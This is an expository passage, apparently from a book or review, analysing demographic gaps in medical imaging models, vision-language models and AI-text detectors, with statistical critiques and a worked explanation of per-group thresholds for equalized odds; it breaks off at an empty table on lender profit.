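Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero, a model trained on chest X-rays paired with radiologists' written reports, without explicit disease labels. To detect pneumonia, it scores how much better an X-ray matches a sentence stating that the patient has pneumonia than one stating that the patient does not.

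The test used about 859,000 X-rays from five collections: MIMIC from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, NIH from Bethesda, PadChest from Spain and VinDr from Vietnam. All five include patients' sex and age, but only MIMIC and CheXpert include race.

On 666 CheXpert images, the model's AUC was 0.94 for fluid around the lungs and 0.92 for both lung opacity and a widened central chest. It performed at least as well as three board-certified radiologists. But for all three findings, its false negative rate differed more between men and women, old and young, and Black and White patients than the radiologists' did. The gap was especially large between White men and Black women.

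The evidence for this comparison is weaker than it looks. Yang and colleagues report p-values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, which is implausible for 666 images. They probably treated 1,000 random resamples of the same images as separate observations. Black patients supplied about 5% of CheXpert's images. At a similar share, about 36 of the 666 would be theirs, and only those with the finding count towards the false negative rate.

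In MIMIC, a far larger dataset with 357,167 images, Yang and colleagues measured how often the model labelled an ill patient as having no finding. This is the false negative rate if any finding counts as positive. The rate was higher for women, for patients aged 18 to 40 and for Black patients, and higher still for combinations such as Black women. It differed by about 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80. Groups with more missed illness also had fewer false alarms.

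Unequal base rates could produce this pattern. Yang and colleagues found that the share of patients with a finding differed significantly between groups, and under Camp's assumptions the group with the lower base rate has the higher FNR and the lower FPR. But the radiologists read the same CheXpert images as the model, with similar overall skill, and their error rates differed less between groups. If that result holds up, unequal base rates do not fully explain the pattern.

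Yang and colleagues also examined 48 findings in PadChest. The FNRs of men and women differed by more than 5 points for 31 of them, and those of the youngest adults and the over-80s differed by more than 20 points for 45. The largest gap by sex was 24 points, for multiple nodules, with a stated margin of error of about 2 points. But only 102 images showed multiple nodules, and even if these were split equally between men and women, the usual formula would give a margin of up to 19 points. Because this gap is the largest of 48, its size is also likely to be partly due to chance.

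In MIMIC, a conventional model trained on labelled diseases had nearly the same AUC for "no finding" as CheXzero (0.84 against 0.85), but CheXzero had smaller gaps. In the other four collections, the conventional model generally had the smaller gaps. Overall accuracy therefore did not determine the size of the gap, and the gap at one hospital did not reliably indicate the gap at another.

### Equal ranking and unequal false alarms

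Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, repeated the comparison with newer models. They took nine public networks that convert images into lists of numbers and trained a simple classifier on each network's output for each of 13 chest findings, which gave 117 models. Each model used one threshold for all patients, set to catch 80% of the positive cases in a validation set.

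Lotfinia and colleagues tested for racial gaps within each hospital separately:

| | MIMIC (Boston) | CheXpert (Stanford) |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant gap in AUC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant gap in FNR | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant gap in FPR | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median gap in FPR | 12 points | 6 points |

The models seem to rank patients about equally well in every racial group, but to give some groups higher scores overall. A single threshold is therefore stricter for some groups than for others, as in the UK police algorithm. Among Boston patients under 40 who did not have the finding, the typical model wrongly flagged 13% of Hispanic patients and 28% of White patients. Among those who had it, the model missed it in 50% of Hispanic patients and 30% of White patients.

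The zeros in the table do not prove that the groups are equal. The median racial gap in AUC in Boston was 6 points, and a gap typically had to exceed about 8 points to be significant. Gaps in the FNR are harder to detect because they are calculated from fewer cases.

Pooling data from two hospitals can create a gap that neither hospital has on its own. When Lotfinia and colleagues combined all the patients, 40 of the 117 models had a significant racial gap in AUC, because the racial groups came from the two hospitals in different proportions. Tests that treat every image as independent can also mislead, since many patients have several images. When the researchers randomly shuffled patients' recorded race, such a test still found a statistically significant gap in FPR 52% of the time. A test that resampled whole patients found one 5% of the time, which is the expected rate. Yang and colleagues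 appear to have resampled images rather than patients, so their margins of error are probably too narrow for MIMIC as well.

Balancing the training data by race did not reduce the FPR gap. The median gap within hospitals was about 10 points for networks trained on balanced data, and 9 points both for those trained on the natural mix and for an untrained network with random settings. For age, by contrast, the AUC differed significantly between age bands in 64 of the 117 models, so the ranking itself was more accurate for some bands than for others.

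Some newer systems write a whole report instead of looking for one finding. *FairLLaVA* tested several of them.

In those results, published as *FairLLaVA* (2026), the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B had the smallest gaps in report quality by race and age, but its overall quality score was less than half the best model's. The retinal benchmark by Restrepo and colleagues contains similar cases. General image-and-text models used without further training had an average AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing, but a better fairness score than general image models with a trained classifier added, which had an AUC of 0.83. Adding a trained classifier to six image-and-text models raised the AUC of most of them and widened the gaps of all six. Only three of the benchmark's ten datasets had the demographic data needed for these comparisons, and only for age and sex.

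A model can also write good reports with only small gaps in quality between groups. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) found no significant difference in its model's report quality by sex, age or race. Among women, however, the average score was 1.13 for White patients and 0.92 for others, so the test may have been too small to detect a real difference. An average quality score also does not distinguish missed findings from false alarms.

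### Adding race and sex to the prompt

CheXzero takes text as well as images, so Yang and colleagues tried describing the patient in the text, with sentences such as "The female patient has pneumonia". This narrowed the gaps for lung opacity and for "no finding", but not for pneumonia, while maintaining overall performance. They conclude that such prompts can help but that the reasons need more study.

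The model could already infer much of this information from the X-ray. A simple classifier trained on its internal numbers identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78 and women with an AUC of 0.92. The radiologists did barely better than chance at identifying race. Yang and colleagues suspect that the gaps arise because the model uses this information as a shortcut, but the model could contain the information without relying on it.

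Stating a patient's demographics might also do harm. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2026) tested three general-purpose models from 2025, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 286 published radiology cases. Each case had eight versions that differed only in the patient's stated race and sex. Of 216 comparisons between races, 10 were statistically significant.

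Horiuchi and colleagues conclude that the models are biased. But they used a 5% significance level and did not correct for the number of tests, so about 11 of the 216 comparisons would be significant by chance alone. GPT-5's accuracy on written descriptions of the images stayed between 80.5% and 82.3% in every version. The experiment tests only the effect of the words, so it can't detect a model that reads the X-rays of one group less well.

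### Subgroups found without demographic labels

Automatic subgroup discovery can find gaps that a breakdown by sex or race misses. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* applied it to the enlarged-heart classifier mentioned earlier. On 22,281 test images, the classifier was 87% accurate but missed 53% of the recorded cases. A classifier that flagged nobody would have been about 85% accurate.

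The search works in three steps:

1. A separate, general-purpose image model converts each X-ray into a list of numbers, which captures features such as the angle of the image or the presence of a tube.
2. A clustering program combines these numbers with the classifier's own score and sorts a validation set into 15 clusters of similar images. It does not use the true diagnoses.
3. The program assigns each test image to a cluster, and the researchers compare the error rates in each cluster with those in all the other images.

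Across the 15 clusters, accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% and sensitivity from 0.10 to 0.98, so the false negative rate (FNR) ranged from 2% to 90%. Across groups defined by recorded attributes, the FNR ranged only from 40% to 61%.

The range is wider partly because the clustering uses the classifier's score, so it can group together images that the classifier scores highly. In one such cluster, the classifier flagged nearly everyone, so its FNR was 2% and its FPR was 98%. That cluster shows where the classifier is overconfident, but the low FNR doesn't mean that the classifier works well there.

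The cluster with an FNR of 90% is more informative. It contained a disproportionate number of men with a high body mass index, and unusual scores were not among its defining features. The FNR was 52% for all men and 53% for the most obese patients, so breaking the results down by sex or by obesity alone would not have revealed the problem. The margin of error was 10 points, so at least four in five cases in the cluster were missed.

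Nobody knows the true hidden subgroups in real data, so the researchers validated the method in other ways. They compared each cluster's error rates with those of the remaining images and, after correcting for the number of tests, found a significant difference in FNR for 7 of the 15 clusters. They also checked whether the images in each cluster had a recognisable feature in common. X-ray angle was the strongest shared feature, while sex had only a mild influence in a third of the clusters. The records offered no clear explanation for several clusters. Two had similar profiles but FNRs 24 percentage points apart.

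To test the search against a known answer, the researchers added two artificial marks to the X-rays, a hospital tag and some bright vertical lines. Each appeared on 80% of the positive training images and 20% of the negative ones, so that a classifier could learn to rely on them. Without any information about the marks, the search separated all four combinations and recovered the differences in accuracy between those groups. Someone who knew about only one mark would have missed much larger gaps caused by the other. But the marks were deliberately conspicuous, and subtler causes in real images may be harder to find.

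### How a faulty label hides a gap

All these error rates depend on how patients are labeled as ill or healthy. Suppose that, in the hospital example from the beginning, doctors diagnose every sick person in group A but only 350 of the 500 sick people in group B, and record the other 150 as healthy. One program reproduces the doctors' records exactly, while another finds everyone who is actually sick.

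| | Copies the records | Finds every sick person |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the records | 100% | 99.85% |
| FNR in B against the records | 0% | 0% |
| FPR in B against the records | 0% | 3.2% |
| True FNR in B | 30% | 0% |

Measured against the records, the first program makes no errors, so it has no gap between groups. The second appears to raise 150 false alarms, all in B, although each of those people is sick. A developer who trusted the records would choose the first program, which misses three in ten sick people in B. Further training on the same records would make other programs more like it.

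### A program that predicted cost instead of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this problem in a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such programs score about 200 million people a year. This program used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs the following year. Health systems took high costs as a sign of great medical need.

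Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, along with their later costs, diagnoses and laboratory results. Patients in the top 3% of scores automatically qualified for the extra care. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

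However, the program looked fair when judged as a predictor of cost. Among patients with the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. The scores were roughly calibrated by group for cost, but not for illness.

Cost and health need differ because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. With the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients can still find it harder to reach a clinic or take time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to discrimination and to distrust of the health system, citing a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

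This gap would remain even if the program predicted cost perfectly. Suppose that everyone with four or more chronic conditions needs the extra care, that each condition costs $2,000 a year, and that Black patients cost $1,800 a year less in total than equally ill White patients. If the program predicts every cost exactly and selects everyone at or above $8,000, White patients qualify with four conditions, but Black patients with four conditions cost $6,200 and do not qualify until they have five. If half of the Black patients who need the care have exactly four conditions, the program misses half of them and none of the White patients who need it. More data or a better model could not improve its cost predictions, because they are already exact.

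Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect of removing the gap by swapping patients near the cutoff. They replaced a White patient just above it with a Black patient just below it whenever the Black patient was sicker, and repeated this until patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps relied on patients' actual illnesses, which a real program would have to predict.

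Obermeyer and colleagues also used the hospital's data to train new models in the same way on the same patients, but with different labels. Changing the label from total cost to the number of active chronic conditions raised the Black share of patients in the top 3% of scores from 14.1% to 26.7%.

The usual measure of accuracy, how well a model predicts cost, would have led to choosing the wrong model. The patients the cost model selected accounted for 16.5% of all later costs, compared with 12.1% for those the illness model selected. The Society of Actuaries had compared the ten most widely used programs, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

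Human review corrected little of the problem. Doctors saw the records of patients with above-average scores and could recommend them for the program. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% under random selection among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if those with the most predicted chronic conditions had been selected.

### Labels taken from radiologists' reports

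Most labels in the large chest X-ray collections come from software that searches radiologists' reports for mentions of each finding. The software can misread a report, and the radiologist may have missed the finding or seen it and not thought it worth mentioning. Lotfinia and colleagues, for example, counted a finding as absent if the report did not mention it. If any of these failures is more common in one group, the labels will make that group look healthier than it is.

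A high measured FPR could then mean either that the model is raising false alarms or that it is detecting disease the report left out. The hidden clusters' error rates are open to the same doubt because they also depend on labels from reports. CheXzero's developers trained their model on reports without labels, which avoids mistakes by the labelling software but not omissions by the radiologists.

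Yang and colleagues also found gaps in the CheXpert test set and in VinDr, where radiologists labelled the images directly. This is some evidence that labels from reports are not the only cause of the measured gaps. But doctors who look at the same X-ray may miss the same things, so a label they agree on can still be wrong.

We also lack evidence that the labels are worse for particular racial groups. Lotfinia and colleagues cite Bernhardt and colleagues' argument that differences in label quality complicate the study of underdiagnosis, but neither they nor Yang and colleagues measured how often the labels were wrong in each group. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the fault in the cost label because they had laboratory results and diagnoses to compare it with. Checking X-ray labels in the same way would require CT scans or records of the later course of the disease, for enough patients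 in every group.

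## Do larger and more accurate models narrow the gap?

The UK police tests compared two face recognition algorithms, and the medical studies compared models that differed in many ways besides accuracy. A more direct test is to measure how the gap changes across many models as accuracy rises. Most of the evidence comes from image recognition models, because researchers can download hundreds of them for free.

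### Household photos from around the world

In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) ranked 98 models by accuracy on ImageNet, the field's standard test, in which a model has to tell apart 1,000 kinds of object. They then tested the same models on two collections of photos that households around the world had taken and labelled themselves. DollarStreet has 38,000 photos from 54 countries, and GeoDE has 61,000 from six regions.

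On DollarStreet, the models did best on photos from Europe and worst on photos from Africa. The accuracy gap between these regions was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest. Accuracy rose for both regions, but almost twice as fast for Europe. On GeoDE, the regions improved at similar rates, and a model's ImageNet accuracy did not predict the size of its gap.

The tripling sounds worse than it is, because a model that recognises almost nothing has almost no gap. The photos in DollarStreet are hard to recognise, and one model that Richards and colleagues examined closely got only 23% of them right. Over a decade, models improved on photos from African households, but by less than on photos from European ones. Citing earlier work, Richards and colleagues say this may be because the photos used for training came disproportionately from Western countries.

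### Misleading cues and worst-group accuracy

Training data can also cause errors by linking the right answer to something irrelevant. Researchers call such links spurious correlations. In CelebA, a collection of 200,000 celebrity photos, few of the blond people are men. A model trained on such photos may treat a woman's face as evidence of blond hair. Such a model will be right about most people but will miss many blond men.

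To detect this, researchers divide the test photos by both the true answer and the cue, and report the accuracy in the worst group. Hair colour and gender give four groups, such as blond men and dark-haired women. Each group contains only positive or only negative cases, so its accuracy is one minus its FNR or FPR. Worst-group accuracy is stricter with these four groups than with just men and women, because correct answers about dark-haired men can't offset errors about blond men.

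### A comparison of 194 models

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) used this measure on 194 public vision-language models in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*. These models, like the chest X-ray model CheXzero, learn from images paired with text and classify a photo by how well it matches short descriptions, such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair". The models had no further training for the tasks.

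Each model was tested on three datasets. ImageNet measured its general ability, and classifying hair colour in CelebA tested it with one misleading cue. UrbanCars has two misleading cues. In its composite images, the model must classify a car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup truck. The background and an added object can both point to the wrong answer, for example when a pickup truck appears on a city street next to a traffic light.

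The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if two rankings of the models agree exactly and around 0 if they are unrelated:

| | ImageNet accuracy | Worst-group accuracy, one cue | Worst-group accuracy, two cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet accuracy | – | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Larger models were generally more accurate on ImageNet, but model size barely predicted worst-group accuracy when there were two misleading cues. The amount of training data remained a moderately good predictor. ImageNet accuracy predicted worst-group accuracy well with one cue but poorly with two.

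Large models often have more training data and newer designs, so Sarridis and colleagues also made 26 comparisons in which only size differed. The larger model had higher ImageNet accuracy in 25 of them, by 2.6 points on average. Its worst-group accuracy was 0.6 points lower on average with one cue and 4.2 points lower with two.

The evidence does not show that model size has a dependable effect on worst-group accuracy when there are several cues, although Sarridis and colleagues conclude that making a model larger reduces it. With two cues, worst-group accuracy rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13, with changes ranging from a fall of 48 points to a rise of 35. The average was a fall of 4.2 points, which could easily be due to chance when results vary this much. The correlation with size was also weak, at 0.05, and rose only to 0.19 when Sarridis and colleagues reworded the descriptions.

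They also looked at how size related to accuracy in different kinds of car image:

| Cues in the image | Correlation of accuracy with model size | Correlation of accuracy with amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues suggest the right answer | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Background misleads | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Added object misleads | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both mislead | 0.16 | 0.54 |

Larger models seem to make better use of context, which helps mainly when the context fits the answer. The groups that were already easy therefore gain most from size. More data was associated with higher accuracy in all four kinds of image.

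The largest of these models had 3.6 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and many current models are far larger. Also, the groups in UrbanCars are made up of pictures rather than people.

### Ordinary training against methods designed for fairness

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm From Vision to LVLMs*, tested larger models, mostly on images of people. They also asked whether bias-mitigation methods do better than ordinary training, which minimises the average loss.

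The study compared ordinary training with 13 other methods on seven datasets. Some change the training data, for example by showing the model more examples from a small group. Others change the training itself, for example by penalising differences between groups, and others adjust the finished model. Every method started from the same small network, ResNet-18.

Tan and colleagues argue that earlier papers often made new methods look good by comparing them with a badly tuned baseline. They therefore searched for the best training settings separately for each method and dataset, with 100 to 200 trials each. For ordinary training, they chose the model that came closest to the best result seen for each group. For the other methods, they looked for a model that improved on this baseline for both groups or, if there was none, one that helped the worse-off group at the expense of the other.

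After this tuning, ordinary training was hard to beat. Twelve of the 13 methods together improved results for both groups in only 22 of 83 tests. The exception was RandAugment, which randomly rotates, shifts or otherwise alters the training images and uses no information about groups. It left neither group worse off on any of the seven datasets:

| Dataset and task | Groups | Worse-off group, ordinary training → RandAugment | Gap between groups |
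|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, wavy hair | Men, women | 83.8% → 83.9% | 6.76 → 6.80 points |
| UTKFace, gender | White, other | 91.8% → 92.2% | 2.26 → 2.34 |
| FairFace, ethnicity | Men, women | 66.3% → 67.7% | 0.87 → 1.44 |
| Facet, visible face | Men, women | 64.3% → 64.9% | 4.31 → 3.78 |
| HAM10000, skin cancer | Younger, older | 84.7% → 84.7% | 4.11 → 4.99 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin cancer | Lighter, darker skin | 88.4% → 90.2% | 2.92 → 2.51 |
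| Waterbirds, type of bird | Water, land background | 84.2% → 84.5% | 2.87 → 3.14 |

The figures are accuracies, except for the two skin cancer datasets, where they are AUCs. With RandAugment, the gap widened slightly on five of the seven datasets, although Tan and colleagues write that the method consistently makes results more equal. Most of these changes in the gap are smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so RandAugment probably helped both groups about equally.

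Methods that penalise differences between groups can narrow the gap in error rates much more. On CelebA, one of them cut the average of the FNR and FPR gaps from 18 points to 6 and lowered accuracy by one point. But it made predictions less accurate for both groups on five of the seven datasets.

Several methods did very well on Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading cue. One cut the average error-rate gap there from 33 percentage points to 2 while raising accuracy, but made almost no difference on the four collections of photos of people. Tan and colleagues warn that a bird's background may be much easier to correct for than differences between groups of people. The same caution applies to the composite car images.

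### Two answers about model size

In one of two tests of model size, Tan and colleagues replaced ResNet-18 with deeper versions of the same network, up to ResNet-101. Overall results improved slightly on most datasets, but the gap between groups showed no clear trend. The choice of optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, usually affected the gap more than depth did. On FairFace, for example, the accuracy gap was 1.9 points with one optimizer and 0.6 with another.

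The other test used four families of large vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. The table shows results for the smallest and largest model in each family, averaged over five of the datasets and excluding the two on skin cancer. The last column gives the gap in error rates between groups, among people with the same true answer. For a yes-or-no task, this is the average of the FNR gap and the FPR gap.

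| Family (billions of parameters) | Accuracy | Worse-off group's accuracy | Accuracy gap | Error-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (7 → 34) | 68.2% → 70.8% | 66.1% → 66.9% | 3.9 → 7.3 points | 12.1 → 6.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7 → 72) | 77.4% → 78.4% | 75.7% → 76.3% | 2.9 → 3.4 | 5.0 → 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 (4 → 27) | 67.3% → 75.8% | 61.6% → 74.4% | 10.5 → 3.2 | 10.9 → 4.7 |
| Llama (11 → 109) | 74.5% → 78.7% | 69.3% → 76.1% | 10.1 → 5.1 | 12.0 → 6.7 |

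In every family, the largest model was more accurate for the worse-off group than the smallest model and had a smaller error-rate gap. But the gap in accuracy between the groups grew in two families and shrank in the other two. Whether size helped therefore depends on whether the groups are compared by error rates, as equalized odds requires, or by accuracy.

The gap did not change steadily with model size either. The middle-sized Qwen model had an accuracy gap of 7.7 points, more than twice that of the smaller or the larger one. In the Llama family, the gap was slightly larger in the 90-billion-parameter model than in the 11-billion one, and fell only in the 109-billion one. That model belongs to a newer generation, so the improvement may have little to do with size.

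LLaVA's average gap rose from 3.9 to 7.3 points almost entirely because of one task, identifying who has wavy hair. Without that task, the average gap would have risen from 3.4 to 3.9 points. The largest LLaVA model was right only 45% of the time on the wavy-hair task, and its accuracy for men and women differed by 21 points. But among people with the same true answer, its error rates for men and women differed by only 2.6 points.

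A model that predicts wavy hair for nearly everyone will have similar false positive and false negative rates for men and women, just as a hospital model that flagged nobody would for its two groups. But the hair model's accuracy for each sex depends mostly on the share who have wavy hair, so the accuracy gap reflects the difference in base rates.

On one task, a larger and more accurate model nearly closed the gap. The tuned ResNet-18 recognised gender in UTKFace photos with 92.8% accuracy and an error-rate gap of 2.4 percentage points between White people and others. The largest Gemma model reached 97.3%, with a gap of 0.8 points. It was more accurate for both groups, even though it had not been trained on that dataset.

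### Detectors of AI-written text

Programs that detect AI-written text are a better-known case of a gap that has narrowed. A false positive here is a human-written text that the detector flags as AI-written. These errors matter because schools and journals may treat the flag as evidence of cheating.

In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven AI-text detectors on 91 English essays by Chinese students and 88 by American eighth-graders. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) reports that the detectors flagged an average of 61.3% of the Chinese students' essays and 5.1% of the Americans'. Liang and colleagues attributed the gap to perplexity, a measure of how hard it is for a language model to predict the next word. AI-written text tends to have low perplexity, but so does text by people with a limited vocabulary.

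*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which reproduces the 2023 study, includes an experiment that supports this explanation. When the researchers used ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the Chinese students' essays, the detectors flagged fewer of them. When they simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the detectors flagged more.

Al Ali and colleagues ran a newer commercial detector, Plagramme, on the same essays. It flagged 23.1% of the Chinese students' essays and none of the Americans'. This is a large improvement on the best detector in 2023, which flagged 48% of the Chinese students' essays, but a gap of 23 points remains. Plagramme's scores were almost unrelated to how predictable the text was, so something else must cause the remaining false positives. The essays are public, so the developers could have trained the detector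 on them.

Plagramme flagged 2% of Czech essays by non-native speakers and 1% of those by native schoolchildren, a difference that was not significant. Non-native writers of Czech make many grammatical errors, which makes their text less predictable. A detector that relied on perplexity might therefore disadvantage non-native writers in English but not in Czech.

Other independent tests show that progress varies greatly between detectors. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (Pratama, 2025) found that GPTZero, ZeroGPT and DetectGPT still disadvantaged non-native authors when tested on abstracts of scholarly papers. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 open detectors on manuscripts by non-native English speakers. Of the texts from before ChatGPT, which were almost certainly human-written, four detectors flagged less than 1% as AI-written, while six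 flagged at least 88%.

If a detector flags fewer than 1% of non-native writers' texts, its FPR for them can't be more than one percentage point above its FPR for native writers. The four best detectors therefore can't have a large FPR gap on such manuscripts. But Park and colleagues used no AI-written texts in this test, so it doesn't show how many the four detectors would miss.

Park and colleagues also compared each manuscript with a version revised by a native-speaking editor. Editing lowered one detector's false positive rate from 16.7% to 7.6% and raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%. Making the English sound more native therefore does not always lower a writer's risk of being falsely accused.

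Companies that sell detectors report much smaller gaps. Pangram gives its detector's FPR as 0.032% for non-native English and 0.01% in general. The non-native rate is about three times as high, but the difference is only about two false accusations per 10,000 texts. Pangram also cites figures from another vendor, Turnitin, whose FPR for texts of at least 300 words is 1.4% for non-native writers and 1.3% for native writers. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that Turnitin did find a significant difference in shorter texts.

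Pangram has a low FPR and still flags most AI-written passages that imitate a human author's style. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 version and found that it missed 10.1% of them. The best detectors may well have almost no gap between native and non-native writers on long texts, but confirming this would require an independent test that compares the two groups on similar texts.

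### Why some gains reach every group

An improvement narrows the gap when it removes more errors for the worse-off group than for others. Detectors that rely less on predictable wording make fewer mistakes about writers with a small vocabulary. But a larger image model that makes better use of the background barely improves at recognizing pickup trucks on city streets. The mortgage models in *Predictably Unequal?* fitted the existing records more closely, yet Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to benefit.

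The household photos provide an experiment on this point. Richards and colleagues took a model trained on ImageNet and retrained only its final layer, the step that turns its internal description of an image into an answer, on photos from DollarStreet:

| | Average accuracy | Gap between regions |
|---|---|---|
| DollarStreet | 23.5% → 76.8% | 17.1 → 5.5 points |
| GeoDE | 65.4% → 77.0% | 4.9 → 1.6 points |

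The GeoDE result is more convincing because the model was not trained on photos from that collection. The rest of the network stayed the same, so it must already have extracted much of the information needed to recognise objects from every region. It lacked examples that linked this information to the right answers.

More data does not always supply such examples. Richards and colleagues found that neither larger models nor larger training sets reduced the gap between regions. DINOv2, a medium-sized model, had the smallest gap on GeoDE, at 2.5 points. Its developers had selected its training data with an automatic procedure.

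Sarridis and colleagues also stress data quality. Models trained on one carefully filtered dataset had an average worst-group accuracy of 79% on UrbanCars, compared with 54% for an unfiltered dataset of similar size. They attribute the whole difference to filtering, but the models also differed in design. In another pair of datasets, both with about a billion images from the same source, the average on UrbanCars was 62% with and without filtering. The models trained on the filtered images were 23 points more accurate on ImageNet, and their worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 28 points higher.

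Filtering can make captions more reliable, but it does not add pictures of pickup trucks in cities. Developers therefore need to check what a dataset contains for the groups on which a model performs poorly, as well as how large and clean it is.

Finished models also need to be compared by group, because models with the same overall accuracy can have very different gaps between groups. As with the most accurate face recognition algorithms that NIST tested, a high accuracy ranking does not guarantee a small gap. Two of the models that Sarridis and colleagues tested had ImageNet accuracies of 83.1% and 83.0%. On UrbanCars, the first had a worst-group accuracy of 86% and the second 31%.

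## Separate decision thresholds for each group

If a finished model still makes more mistakes about one group than another, a developer can keep the model and change the rule that converts its scores into decisions. Moving a shared threshold may only replace one gap with another, as it did in the UK police test. Setting a separate threshold for each group lets the developer adjust each group's error rates independently.

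Setting a separate decision threshold for each group is the most common form of post-processing, which changes the decisions made from a model's scores without retraining it. It works even on a purchased system whose inner workings are secret. Choosing the thresholds requires past cases with known outcomes and group membership. Applying them usually requires knowing each new person's group, which the law may not allow a decision-maker to use.

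### How to equalize both error rates

Hardt and colleagues worked out how to do this when they proposed equalized odds. Each threshold gives a group one FPR and one true-positive rate. Plotting these pairs for every threshold, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the true-positive rate on the vertical, produces the group's ROC curve. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the model flags nobody, to the top right, where it flags everybody. The better the score separates positive from negative people, the closer the curve comes to the top left corner.

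The method has five steps:

1. Draw the ROC curve for each group.
2. Add the points that randomization can reach. Applying one threshold to a random half of a group and another threshold to the rest gives error rates halfway between the two.
3. Find the points that every group can reach. At any of these, all groups have the same FPR and the same true-positive rate.
4. Choose the cheapest of these points, given the cost of a false alarm and the cost of a miss.
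5. Give each group the threshold that produces this point, or a random mixture of two thresholds if no single one does.

When a group has two thresholds, the model flags everyone in the group who scores above the higher one and nobody who scores below the lower one. It flags people who score between them with a fixed probability.

Take the earlier test with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, for 10,000 people in group A (base rate 50%) and 10,000 in group B (20%). If a miss and a false alarm are equally costly, the method gives these results:

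| | FNR in A | FNR in B | FPR in A | FPR in B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 10% | 43.75% | 10% | 1.6% | 90% |
| Equalized odds | 41.6% | 41.6% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 81.2% |

To reach equality, the test flags a random 65% of the high scorers in A. In B it flags all the high scorers and a random 5% of the low scorers. It now misses 1,578 more positive people in A and only 44 fewer in B, so it achieves equality almost entirely by making the test worse for A. People in A with identical scores also get different decisions by chance, which is the kind of random change that Chen and colleagues oppose in medicine.

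Equalizing the groups' error rates lowers accuracy much less when the test is more accurate. If the scores are 0.99 and 0.01, accuracy falls from 99% to 98%, a loss of one percentage point instead of nine.

### What it costs to find more positive people

Equal opportunity is easier to achieve because only the FNR has to match across groups. Each group can stay on its own ROC curve, and if the score is continuous, one fixed threshold per group is enough. But the developer still has to decide whether to identify more of the actual positives in group B or fewer of those in group A.

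Finding more of the positives in B can add many false positives. Out of every 1,000 people in B, 200 are positive, and the 90% accurate test misses 87 or 88 of them. Lowering B's false negative rate from 43.75% to A's 10% means finding about 67 more. These people all have low scores, and only one in ten low scorers is positive, so the test has to accept 675 low scorers, of whom 607 are false positives. This raises B's false positive rate from 1.6% to 77.5%.

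The more accurate test doesn't reduce the number of false positives much. With scores of 0.99 and 0.01, the FNR is 4.0% in B and 1% in A, so matching A's rate requires finding only about six more positives per 1,000 people in B. But only one in a hundred low scorers is now positive, so finding those six still produces about 600 false positives. With either test, matching A's rate means finding roughly three quarters of the positives missed in B, and because all low scorers have the same score, about three quarters of them have to be classified as positive.

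Real scores are graded, so this usually adds far fewer false positives. Suppose that 150 of the 875 low scorers in the 90% test score 0.45 and the other 725 just under 0.03. With a threshold of 0.5, the test makes the same errors as before. Lowering the threshold for B to 0.4 also flags the 150 people who score 0.45, about 67 of whom are positive. The FNR falls to 10%, and the change adds about 80 false positives instead of 607.

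With the original two scores, equalizing the FNRs by flagging more people in B does less total harm than finding fewer positive people in A only if a miss is more than about 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm. A hospital that minimized its total number of errors would treat the two as equally bad, so it would close the gap by missing more sick people in A. To avoid this, it has to give misses enough extra weight or rule out raising any group's FNR.

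### A lender's profit under five rules

Hardt and colleagues applied the method to 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, for Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people. They counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. Their hypothetical lender makes money on a group of borrowers if at least 82% do not default, so lending to a defaulter costs it about 4.6 times as much as turning away someone who would not default.

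| Rule | What has to be the same for every group | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
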